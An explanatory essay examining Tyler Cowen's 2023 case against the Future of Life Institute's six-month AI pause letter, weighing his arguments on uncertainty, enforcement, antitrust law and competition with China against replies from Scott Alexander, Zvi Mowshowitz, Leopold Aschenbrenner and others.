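# Tyler Cowen's 2023 case against the six-month AI pause letter

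## The pause letter and Cowen's case for going ahead with AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May. The economist Tyler Cowen opposed the letter in blog posts and a Bloomberg column. Several writers who answered him share most of his views on technology and growth, which makes it easier to see where they disagree.

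### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called for a pause only in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month (Reason, 2023). GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

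The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, watermark synthetic content, settle who is liable for harm and fund safety research. Work on existing systems could continue. In a footnote, FLI listed technologies that societies had already held back, including human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. The signatories also argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable.

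In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023), FLI argued that the total computation in a training run is a fair proxy for a model's power, so a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 could apply above some threshold. FLI also conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped the pause would gather political will for it. FLI cited as a precedent the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) agreed on rules for resuming them.

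FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other non-profits. The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. Jeremy Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A few names were false because the letter leaked before FLI had a way to check them.

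GPT-4 was a large part of the reason so many people signed the letter. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI, wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that the model was acing Advanced Placement exams in biology and macroeconomics, and that it could edit images through their source code without having been programmed to. He thought extreme caution "far from absurd". The companies were still in a hurry. The Conversation reported that a senior Microsoft executive had described "very, very high" pressure from the chief executive to release such models quickly.

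### Cowen's texts

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who directs the Mercatus Center, a research centre there, and Emergent Ventures, a grant programme, as the Niskanen Center introduces him. With Alex Tabarrok he started the economics blog Marginal Revolution in August 2003, according to his podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2023). His writings on the pause and the risk behind it all date from the spring of 2023:

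- 27 March: *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a Marginal Revolution essay that does not mention the letter.
- Late March: *The permanent pause?*, his first post on the letter itself, mostly about regulators and politics.
- 30 March: *Thursday assorted links*, a list of links in which he answers a critic of the essay at length.
- 3 April: the Bloomberg column *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, which he excerpted on the blog that month under the title *The game theory of an AI pause*.
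- Early May: a reprint of the essay in The Free Press, an online magazine with a general readership.
- May: a column on who counts as an expert on AI, which the Star Tribune reprinted.

The essay came out two days before the letter made the news. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Cowen had stated his position a few days before the letter. The essay is Cowen's fullest statement of why he thinks AI should go ahead at all, and the objections to the pause in his later posts depend on its argument.

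### The essay of 27 March

Cowen begins by arguing that nearly every living American has known both American dominance over much of the world, with the physical safety that came with it, and an absence of "truly radical technological change". He calls this living in a bubble outside history. He thinks AI is about to bring radical technological change, and that the wars or threats of war over Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance and the safety it brought.

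The economics writer Noah Smith (2023) praised the essay the next day but disputed this premise, because he thought technological change had been radical for over a decade. Mowshowitz doubted it too, having grown up with rotary telephones. Their objection to the history is fair, but it doesn't defeat Cowen's argument, which requires only that AI will bring bigger changes than people are used to. Mowshowitz accepts that claim.

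Cowen then says that the calm is ending whatever anyone decides. He raises the objection that no one would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is no longer possible, because there is "no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". Since people will face radical uncertainty anyway, he says, they should ask whether they will get anything in return for it.

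Cowen also argues that people cannot predict the long-term effects of major technologies. Nobody at the start of the printing press foresaw what it would bring, and he partly attributes the scientific revolution, the wars of religion and Mao's Red Book to it. Nobody foresaw the results of fire or fossil fuels either. Yet he thinks anyone rerunning history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat". He says people can forecast the near term imperfectly, but beyond that he recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including human extinction.

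Cowen also offers a reason why clever people reach gloomier conclusions. Destruction is easy to describe ("boom!"), while an account of how a whole society adapts and holds together is long and never complete. He argues that people who reason from a blank slate will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they go on, whatever the truth is. He is criticizing LessWrong, the web forum where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had argued for years that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. His remedy is for people to rely on their "inner Hayekian", a reference to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge a society depends on is scattered among millions of people and no single mind can collect it.

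Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge". He argues that cheaper intelligence would bring immense benefits and could help against other existential risks (threats of extinction or permanent collapse). Going ahead might also prolong American leadership, and he does not want to wait for a "more Chinese" version of the problem. He also doubts that a civilisation afraid of more intelligence has much of a future.

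Cowen still supports safety work. In the same essay he backs work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and says he has paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures. In the Star Tribune column he wrote that safety comes from building and then fixing problems along the way, "sometimes even in a hurried fashion". He disagrees with FLI about the order, since FLI wanted justified confidence before development. If Cowen is right about prediction, no radical technology, including the printing press, could have met that standard when it was new.

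### The uncertainty argument and its critics

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within three days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude from "we can't predict anything about it" that "it'll be fine". He gives the example of astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but that wouldn't lead anyone to conclude there was nothing to worry about.

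Alexander tried three sounder versions of the argument. First, Cowen might have meant that inventions have almost never threatened to wipe out humanity, so the starting estimate should be very low. But one could instead use the precedent of hominids. More intelligent species have arisen from earlier ones several times, and by Alexander's account each wiped out its predecessor. Second, Cowen might have meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, and so has a chance of about 1%. By that reasoning, anyone could lower the estimated danger from the starship by thinking up more stories about friendly aliens. Third, he might have meant that an unproven danger counts as zero, as some doctors assumed about human transmission early in the coronavirus pandemic. Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, and he complained that "distant possibility" could mean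 almost any number.

The starship example is a strong argument that ignorance about an outcome does not make it unlikely. But Alexander's own rule, that a statement one knows nothing about should get a probability of 50%, is wrong. "AI kills everyone", "AI rules over a surviving humanity" and "humans stay in charge" are mutually exclusive, yet at 50% each their probabilities add up to 150%. As he found with the hundred futures, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A probability has to come from some view of how the world works.

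Mowshowitz, who agrees with Cowen about nearly every other technology, did offer such a view. He argued that humans have come out well from past inventions because human intelligence directed events and the tools had no aims of their own. Once the strongest intelligence is no longer human, he said, most of the possible outcomes are bad by human standards, and the good ones need specific things to go right. He denied that this takes a long chain of reasoning, because it rests on the idea that much more powerful things displace weaker ones. He also thought people could have predicted that humans would use fire to master nature and spread over the Earth, even without foreseeing the details.

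That last point seriously weakens Cowen's case, because the worry about AI is broad in just this way. Mowshowitz is less convincing when he appeals to the range of all possible minds, most of which would not care about people. Developers train AI systems on human writing and keep the ones people find useful, rather than drawing minds at random. Whether that is enough was an open technical question in 2023. Cowen offers a different picture in the Star Tribune column, where he says that intelligence is "by no means the dominant factor in social affairs", that it comes in many dimensions, and that different AI systems might check one another as human institutions do. If he is right, an AI would need more than superior intelligence to take control.

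Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher who later joined OpenAI, disputed the claim that nobody can foresee these things. Cowen had recommended his writing on alignment. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner recalled that a year earlier Cowen had responded to a warning that human-level AI could come soon by saying such forecasts made his head hurt. Progress then came quickly. Many of those who had expected it were building the systems themselves, and they were worried. Several of the main researchers behind GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had left to found the rival laboratory Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within twenty years at about 5%.

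A good record of forecasting AI progress probably lends some credibility to warnings of catastrophe. The forecasters of rapid progress could extend a measured trend, since models had improved fairly smoothly as developers added computation and data, but there is no such trend for extinction. Their 2023 warning, however, was partly about the present. They did not know how to control systems much more capable than the ones they had, and builders are well placed to know that. Cowen answered in his May column, about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that AI experts are not experts on the wider effects of AI. He pointed to Albert Einstein, who in 1939 urged the United States to build atomic weapons and later regretted it. This argument carries some weight on jobs or geopolitics, but much less on whether engineers can control their own machines.

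### Cowen's rejoinder

On 30 March Cowen called Alexander's post "a gross misrepresentation". He wrote that Alexander had ignored the critical point that AI was happening anyway, and had not engaged with historical reasoning, Hayek, Knightian uncertainty or China. He told people worried about AI to "radically expand" the kinds of argument they can handle. He also complained that the letter's signatories were a narrow group, and asked where the clergy, politicians and historians were.

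Cowen's complaint that Alexander misrepresented him is about half right. Alexander's quotation omits the paragraphs between the sentence about distant possibilities and the call to take the plunge, where Cowen says that stasis is over and lists what AI might bring. Someone who read only Alexander's reply would not know that the essay gives any other reason for going ahead. But Cowen does make the argument that Alexander attacks. He writes that extinction is distant because every other future is distant too, and that the comparison "should not impress you very much". Alexander answered Cowen's rejoinder, and in *Open Thread 270* he sent readers back to the original essay to judge for themselves.

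Cowen's complaint about the signatories is weaker. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent names includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020, and by 5 May it also included the economist Daron Acemoglu and a retired American diplomat. Computer scientists do dominate the list, and it has no clergy.

Cowen seems to use "historical reasoning" to mean judging an abstract argument by how similar arguments and technologies have turned out. This is sensible up to a point, but both sides can find precedents in history. Aschenbrenner cited the Cold War, when stray geese nearly set off a nuclear early-warning system, and the disappearance of the Neanderthals. The printing press and fire have a further problem as precedents, because any record people can consult comes from a species that survived. That record could not contain the species' own extinction,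 even if the danger had been high.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, defines Knightian uncertainty as the situation in which people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes they can imagine. They may know that an action could end in any of five bad ways but have little or no idea how likely each one is. This definition does not by itself favor any course of action. A well-known rule for such cases is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and if extinction is a possible result of racing ahead and a less likely one of waiting, a cautious person will want to wait. Cowen would answer that waiting has terrible possible outcomes as well. He may be right, but he would then be comparing dangers and no longer arguing from agnosticism.

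Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, took the idea more seriously than most of Cowen's critics. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), he suggests that many disagreements about AI arise because some people report what their own model of the future implies, while others first allow for everything their model may have missed. Someone who sees almost no way for humanity to survive might put the chance of extinction at 90% under the first approach, and at 50% or even 10% under the second. Allowing for what a model may have missed is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but it also rules out figures close to zero, so it doesn't support calling the risk "distant".

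A commenter under Ngo's post added that doubting one's own model is comforting only if the belief one falls back on is comforting. Cowen falls back on comforting beliefs, which he gives in the Star Tribune column: decentralised societies are fairly robust, the world has survived major technological upheavals before, and intellectuals too easily talk themselves into doom. He grants that the debate is "still largely about priors", the beliefs people hold before they look at the particular case. This is a better defence than the one in the essay, but in making it Cowen concedes that his confidence comes from these beliefs about society, which are as open to argument as Mowshowitz's beliefs about intelligence.

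### Whether "no stasis" stands without it

The uncertainty argument largely fails, but Cowen's claim that stasis is over does not depend on it. That claim rests on the state of the world in 2023, when several institutions already had these models, the models were cheap to run and very popular, and businesses and armies wanted them. Cowen's sharpest critics accepted this. Mowshowitz said he had no hope of preventing GPT-5, and Aschenbrenner wrote that "we're taking the plunge alright".

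But Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner drew other conclusions from Cowen's "no stasis" argument. Mowshowitz said that if everyone must eventually board some plane, he would work on aeroplane safety. Aschenbrenner wanted an emergency programme of alignment research, with independent auditors testing each powerful model before release. "No stasis" is a good answer to someone who wants the world of 2019 back, but it does not by itself answer the letter, which asked for something between stopping all change and rushing ahead. FLI wanted to halt the largest training runs for at least six months while everything else went on.

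Cowen cannot be agnostic about the size of the danger and still be sure that we should "take the plunge", because he has to weigh the danger a pause would remove against the harm a delay would do. Take Aschenbrenner's 5% and suppose, for illustration, that a pause removed a hundredth of that risk. With eight billion people alive, that would avoid four million deaths on average. At Alexander's 33%, the figure is about 26 million. In the Bloomberg column, Cowen asks whether a paused laboratory's AI might have helped to cure cancer. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so a pause that put off a complete cure by six months would lead to about five million deaths. On these assumptions, the lives saved and lost nearly balance at 5%, but a pause would save far more lives than it lost at 33% and lose far more than it saved at 0.1%.

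Cowen's uncertainty argument avoids this problem when he applies it to what a six-month pause could achieve. In a column that BusinessWorld ran as *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), he imagines that everyone had stopped developing social media for six months in 2006 to think about its harms. People still dispute those harms, so six months would probably have taught them little. In *The permanent pause?* he doubts that one can halt progress and keep improving safety tests, and on 30 March he added that "we can't fix for more safety until we see more of the progress". FLI could reply that it wanted the time to write protocols and arrange audits, which doesn't require predicting the future, and that GPT-4 itself had barely been studied. Still, his argument exposes a weakness in the letter, since FLI admitted that six months would not be enough. Aschenbrenner, who thought a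 5% risk "still scary high", also expected a six-month pause in 2023 to accomplish little.

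## Could a pause be enforced, and would it end?

Cowen expected politicians to take over any pause, whatever the laboratories intended. In *The permanent pause?*, on Marginal Revolution, he quoted FLI's list of new institutions and said few people oppose most of them, but he doubted that anyone could build them well or soon. He asked whether regulation works as hoped even in simpler fields than AI, and how well the signatories expected Congress to handle the next debt-ceiling crisis. He also wondered, sarcastically, whether the new regulator might be "as good as the CDC", the American public health agency. He found no sign in the letter of public choice economics, which studies how incentives shape what politicians, officials and interest groups do.

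In *Second-guess AI 'experts'*, a reprint of his May column, Cowen (2023) complained that during the pandemic the United States botched its testing, kept schools closed far too long and vaccinated people too slowly, while public health experts often had the dominant voice. He feared that the country was about to trust the wrong experts again.

On 12 April 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause*, which partly answers Cowen's complaint that the letter lacked "concrete, practicable recommendations". It makes seven recommendations, which add detail to the letter's own list. For example, governments would grant access to large amounts of computing power only after a risk assessment, and some developers would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they weren't negligent. These recommendations are concrete enough, but they don't answer Cowen's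 question about how officials will use such powers once companies and politicians start pressuring them.

Mowshowitz thought it was unfair to ask this of a two-page letter. He compared it to opposing a ceasefire until everyone has agreed on the trade deals that will follow. He granted that regulation usually disappoints and stifles innovation, but added that regulators are rather good at slowing things down, which might be what an existential risk calls for. This reply is good for someone who mainly fears extinction, but weaker for FLI, which also promised the public the benefits of AI and needed competent regulators to deliver them.

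### Who would have to stop

Cowen argues that nobody could enforce a pause, mostly in one long passage of his Marginal Revolution post of 30 March. He says the models are popular and useful, and that normal people don't find them "gross", as they do cloning. He writes that the Consumer Product Safety Commission "isn't going to ban them, sorry!" and reports "remarkably little panic" in Washington about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. He also says that open-source models are already out, and that the cost of training large models is "not obviously so large any more".

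Much of Cowen's argument here is against banning chatbots, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not proposed. In its FAQ, FLI said that people could keep using systems already on the market, and that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors". Mowshowitz counted at most four organisations that could train anything above GPT-4 in the next six months. He thought training was the best place to intervene because it is slow and expensive and takes a lot of specialised equipment, so he disagreed with Cowen about future models. He agreed with him about models already released, having little hope of controlling what people built on top of GPT-4 and almost none of controlling Llama, a Meta model that was already circulating.

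Figures from 2023 support Mowshowitz on the next models. The April brief from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited an estimate that GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation as the next closest model and about seventy times as much as GPT-3. Such a training run needed thousands of specialised chips for months. FLI argued that governments could monitor these runs because so few companies supply the chips.

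OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could only estimate the limit FLI wanted every laboratory to respect. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* raises other questions, such as who would do the measuring and whether anyone could write a rule without loopholes. It also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require uranium and centrifuges that are hard to obtain and have few uses. Data and computing power have many permitted uses, so an inspector who finds a busy data centre would still have to work out what it is computing.

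Laboratories could also make a model more capable without training a bigger one, and a limit on training runs would not prevent this. OpenAI gave GPT-4 plug-ins, which connect it to outside services, less than two weeks after releasing it. Mowshowitz thought that if GPT-4 was dangerous at all, the danger would come from such additions.

There were already reasons to doubt Cowen's forecast about Washington. Mowshowitz quoted a Fox News headline from the same days about Democrats and Republicans uniting behind calls to regulate AI. Calls to regulate fall far short of a ban, and Cowen was right about the near term. But the newsletter writer Parekh reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, despite their popularity.

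The historian Niall Ferguson, whose column in BusinessWorld quotes Cowen on social media, was pessimistic because of past attempts at arms control. The Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear research, and it kept researching biological weapons even after a convention against them took effect in 1975. AI might be harder still to stop because private companies do most of the work, producing 32 significant models in 2022 against three from universities. But Ferguson credits the treaties with limiting the number of nuclear powers. His history supports a weaker claim than Cowen's "live with it!", which is that restraint is slow and incomplete.

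### Small firms

In the excerpt from his Bloomberg column posted on Marginal Revolution, Cowen asks about a small company that is running an experiment but is nowhere near an effective product. He says a six-month suspension would damage its prospects and "entrench the incumbents", and that the company might even have been working on very good alignment methods.

But such a company would not have had to suspend anything, because FLI asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which a small firm could not afford to build. If the pause had changed the competition, it would have helped smaller rivals, since only the leaders would have stopped. Mowshowitz listed the opposite worry, that OpenAI would lose its lead, among the reasonable objections to the letter, although he thought six months was too short to matter.

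The entrenchment argument is stronger against the audits and risk assessments FLI wanted afterwards, because large companies can absorb their cost more easily. Mowshowitz conceded that a pause enforced by government would "lock in current winners". A long pause would eventually affect smaller firms too, because better chips and algorithms make any given level of capability cheaper to reach.

### What a voluntary pause would involve

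Cowen opens the Bloomberg column by arguing that the "mere announcement of a voluntary pause" would attract attention from regulators and Congress, "and perhaps investigations", and that politicians would then polarise the issue. In an earlier objection to *The permanent pause?*, Mowshowitz said that a saying about temporary government programmes did not apply to the first step because it was an agreement among a few laboratories.

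Cowen was right about the first step, but FLI's fallback was a government moratorium, and it hoped that even a voluntary pause would build political will. Cowen and FLI therefore predicted much the same thing about Congress, but FLI welcomed the prospect. Mowshowitz also thought a regulator was coming with or without a pause. If so, the laboratories could not have kept politics out by refusing to pause.

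American competition law is another reason to think that government would get involved. Mowshowitz was too confident when he dismissed as "simply false" the objection that companies may not legally agree to pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts ordinarily treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever their reasons. The Supreme Court once refused to let an association of engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition endangered public safety. A laboratory that stops on its own under public pressure runs little risk, but the commitments, inspections and penalties that let rivals trust one another also prove that they have an agreement.

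Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks. But FLI had asked for a "public and verifiable" pause, which is the legally dangerous kind. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at set thresholds. Cowen was therefore right that a serious voluntary pause would draw in the government, though he didn't give the best reason for it.

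Mowshowitz defended the six-month pause mainly by arguing that it would have almost no direct effect on the pace of progress. OpenAI could keep collecting data, improving its methods and refining GPT-4, then train GPT-5 half a year later using techniques that had improved for nearly that long. He thought the pause would be valuable as practice, because laboratories that had once managed to stop together would find it easier to do so again when it mattered.

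This is the most persuasive argument for the letter, but it depends on the laboratories agreeing. None of them paused, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Even the letter's sympathisers were unenthusiastic about its terms. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate later in 2023 whose organisers could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Scott Alexander called it a watered-down compromise that people had signed to support one or another of the positions behind it.

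Cowen also warned of a "talent drain" from some of America's most innovative companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, similarly worried in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if only some countries imposed a pause by law, many researchers would go elsewhere to keep scaling up AI. That seems plausible for a long legal ban, but many people seem unlikely to emigrate during a six-month pause when their employers would still need them for everything except the largest training runs. Irving suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company pausing alone could move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals did not follow.

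### What would let training resume

Cowen's best question, in his Bloomberg column, is "exactly what kind of proof" would allow progress to resume. Aaronson similarly asked the signatories when anyone would know that it was safe to go on, and why the same precaution wouldn't apply forever. He was more open to a pause than Cowen, however, and said that one major tragedy caused by generative AI might persuade him to support one.

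FLI had no good answer about when the pause would end. The letter set a minimum of six months and no maximum. In the April brief, FLI said the pause would last until laboratories had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is a very demanding standard of proof. Mowshowitz called this his biggest worry about the letter. He thought the burden of proof was "not so far from a de facto ban", and heavier than the one American drug and nuclear regulators impose. He would have dropped the requirement that a system's overall effects be positive, and asked only for certainty that people could contain it and that it posed no existential risk. His own answer to Aaronson was a set of robust checks showing that models were nowhere near the dangerous thresholds.

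That test is better than FLI's because engineers can at least try to run it. In another column, published in the Butler Eagle, Cowen argues against requiring proof that AI systems will do no harm before licensing them, partly because users will be at fault for some of the harm. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) doubted that companies could prove their systems safe even within decades without an incredible breakthrough in understanding how the models work. He added that waiting makes restarting more dangerous, because computing power accumulates during a pause and capabilities could jump when it ends. A nervous society might therefore keep extending the pause.

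Cowen thought safety testing might not be separable from progress in AI, but the experience of early 2023 suggests that testers were short of time. One of Aaronson's colleagues signed the letter because researchers had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT that GPT-4 made obsolete a few months later. ARC, the outside group that checked GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, had worked on a version substantially weaker than the one OpenAI released. Researchers in that position could learn a good deal from six months with the same model. Cowen is right about a long pause, though, because they could not learn much about the dangers of a model that nobody had built.

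Cowen offers little more than an old Washington saying as evidence that a pause would become permanent. FLI's own precedents are mixed. Biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA under the rules they drew up at Asilomar, but human cloning never resumed. A likely explanation is Cowen's own observation that people find cloning gross and GPT models useful. A product with millions of happy customers, business users and military buyers has powerful supporters, and public choice theory predicts that they would lobby hard to end a pause. Grace (2026) makes a related argument in *Live disagreements with people around me*, comparing the fear of never restarting AI to that of a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again.

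But officials have incentives too. A regulator who approves a disastrous model will get the blame, while hardly anyone will notice the cures that a blocked model might have led to. If the pause had a fixed end date, the companies' lobbyists would only have to stop politicians from renewing it, but under FLI's standard of proof they would need an official to declare the technology safe. Cowen's fear is therefore reasonable for a legal moratorium with that standard, but much less so for a six-month agreement among four laboratories.

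### Yudkowsky's permanent ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in Time on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) called a six-month pause better than nothing but said he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little. Under his proposal, states would track every specialised chip sold and lower the limit on computation as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike, even in a country that had not joined the agreement.

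Cowen called Yudkowsky's proposal to strike data centres "the call for violence" and asked whether the strikes would extend to Beijing or Tel Aviv. He credited Yudkowsky with consistency, but thought that an argument leading to this conclusion needed "a rather radical reexamination". Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how dangerous such strikes would be. One pointed out that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Others replied that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, and that bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal.

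Yudkowsky could still be right about the danger even though his conclusion is ugly, and if everyone will otherwise die, a risk of war could be worth taking. But Cowen's objection is strong against anyone who thinks the danger is real but modest, because a permanent ban would need this kind of enforcement whether or not its supporters said so. Mowshowitz, who was glad FLI had published the letter, admitted that he had no idea how to enforce a lasting ban without "extreme dystopian nightmares".

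## Would a pause hand the lead to China?

Cowen thought the most important objection to a pause was that Congress could not stop a laboratory in Beijing. He called this the "all-critical China argument" in his Marginal Revolution post of 30 March, but he never set it out in one place, so readers have to piece it together from several texts.

Cowen's argument starts from the claim, in his 27 March essay on Marginal Revolution, that Americans "are right now the AI leaders". He thinks the lead matters because AI might extend American hegemony "just a bit more", and in the Bloomberg column he warns that a slowdown would "damage US national security". He also doubts that China would stop. BusinessWorld quotes him asking who is to say that Chinese companies would pause just because American ones had. He sees no chance of a treaty either, since countries can't revive the World Trade Organization,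 make the United Nations work or end the war in Ukraine. If he is right on all four points, the United States would lose part of a valuable lead by pausing and gain nothing in return.

Cowen also doubted that America could protect its lead by slowing China down instead. He wrote that the Chips Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, was unlikely to change what China could do in the medium term and might even speed it up. He did not separately discuss the export controls of October 2022, which limited sales of advanced AI chips to China and seem to have mattered more than he expected. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in 2026 that a shortage of computing power, partly caused by the controls, was holding Chinese laboratories back.

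Cowen was right that America led. In December 2022 he had told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that the United States was "by far, number one", although he had heard from people he trusted that China was ahead in surveillance and in managing swarms of drones. He added that he found American dominance worrying and not entirely healthy. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a June 2023 Foreign Affairs article, Toner, Xiao and Ding put the gap in language models at two or three years, perhaps more, going by what Chinese researchers had told them. They also found 17 Chinese models that used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three that used Chinese-made ones. When Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, it showed only prerecorded examples.

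Their conclusion was the opposite of Cowen's, though they were writing about regulation rather than a pause. They thought a country so far ahead had room to be careful, and they recalled the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on Soviet advantages that did not exist.

### How much of the lead a pause would cost

A small formula makes the disagreement easier to see. It is only an illustration. Let L be the leader's lead in months, P the length of the pause in months, and s the share of its normal pace that the rival keeps while the leader stands still. Then:

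lead left after the pause = L − sP

If America began with a 24-month lead, the low end of the 2023 estimate, and paused for six months while China continued at its usual pace, America would still lead by 18 months. If China slowed to half its usual pace during the pause, America would lead by 21 months.

A pause might slow China too, because so much of its progress came from copying. Toner and colleagues wrote that Chinese teams relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad, and they compared China to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream. Over six months, though, the effect would probably be small.

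A country two years behind still has two years of other people's results to copy, and FLI wanted to stop large training runs while research and publication continued. Chinese laboratories' reliance on copying would matter more in a long pause, as they approached the frontier and ran out of things to imitate.

China might also speed up. In the debate that Alexander summarised for Astral Codex Ten, Nora Belrose predicted that governments outside a pause would pour money into AI to get ahead while they had the chance. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* similarly argues that the Chinese Communist Party has often redirected capital quickly once it saw a strategic opportunity. But if China started 24 months behind and doubled its usual pace, it would still have been 12 months behind at the end of a six-month pause. It would have had to move four times as fast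 as before to catch up in that time.

The Future of Life Institute was probably right to say in its FAQ that six months is too short for others to catch up. It also said that nobody "wins" by developing systems that may be uncontrollable, but this second argument persuades only people who already think the next models would be that dangerous, and Cowen did not.

If China kept its normal pace, a pause that reliably ended after six months would shrink a 24-month American lead by about a quarter, while a two-year pause would eliminate it. Cowen expected politicians to keep extending any pause they controlled, so his China argument depends heavily on his argument about politics.

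### Israel and Japan

In the column excerpt on Marginal Revolution, Cowen also asks what Israel or Japan might do if the United States, their most important ally, stopped work on AI. He suggests that "GPT-like models" would spread to more countries, which he says is exactly what the pause's supporters wanted to avoid.

That misdescribes FLI's proposal, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a Japanese copy of GPT-4 would not have broken it. An ally could not easily have built a more powerful model in six months either, because so few organisations anywhere could train one. The worry is more reasonable for a pause of several years, because money and researchers could move. But American Affairs has since argued that only the United States and China can realistically compete at the frontier, and that the hopes of middle powers such as Britain and France are outdated.

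### China's own rules

Eight days after Cowen's column appeared, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Companies would have to submit their systems for an official security assessment before public release, and the output would have to reflect "the core values of socialism". Meyer (2023) reported in *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots* that shares in Baidu, Alibaba and SenseTime fell that day, and he doubted that the China threat was still such a solid argument against "taking a breather". Ezra Klein of the New York Times thought the rules were much stricter than anything America or Europe had in mind, and became very sceptical that there was a race at all.

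The draft was demanding. Huang and Curl, in *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations*, explain that developers would have to guarantee the accuracy and objectivity of their training data, and that they would have three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content to keep it from doing so again. Nobody knew how to do some of this reliably. But Huang and Curl also point out that the rules did not cover development work on models that companies kept from the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the draft did not address the government's own use of AI.

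The Chinese draft was nearly the opposite of FLI's proposal, because it restricted products and did not cover unreleased models. A Chinese laboratory could have complied fully while training a model more powerful than GPT-4 for the army.

Robert Wright took up Klein's point in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* and saw part of this problem. He conceded that Beijing might be trying to keep research under central control rather than slow it, but he thought central control usually slows things anyway.

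Beijing softened the rules in July. The final version applied only to services for the public and promised to give development and security equal importance. L-squared's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms* still found them burdensome. Registration could take two or three months, and one employee was in touch with the regulators almost three times a week. The best Chinese models were still less capable than GPT-4, though L-squared could not say how much of that was due to the rules. This is decent evidence that China was willing to hold back its chatbots for political control, but weak evidence that it would have stopped training larger models because America had.

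Wright's other reply was that America could lose to China by moving too fast. He found it hard to imagine China conquering the United States, and much easier to imagine American society breaking down under a flood of bots, fake videos and sudden unemployment while China watched. He called America the canary in the coal mine. Speed can indeed harm the leader too, but this is an incomplete defence of the pause letter. The agents and bots that worried him ran on models that companies had already released, which the pause would not have affected.

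### What the lead is worth

Alexander eventually answered Cowen's side on China in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that no country really won a race for electricity, cars or computers. A few inventors got rich, but every developed country ended up with the technology, and the balance of power hardly moved. He treats nuclear weapons as an exception because a country either has them or doesn't. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind has a slightly worse version.

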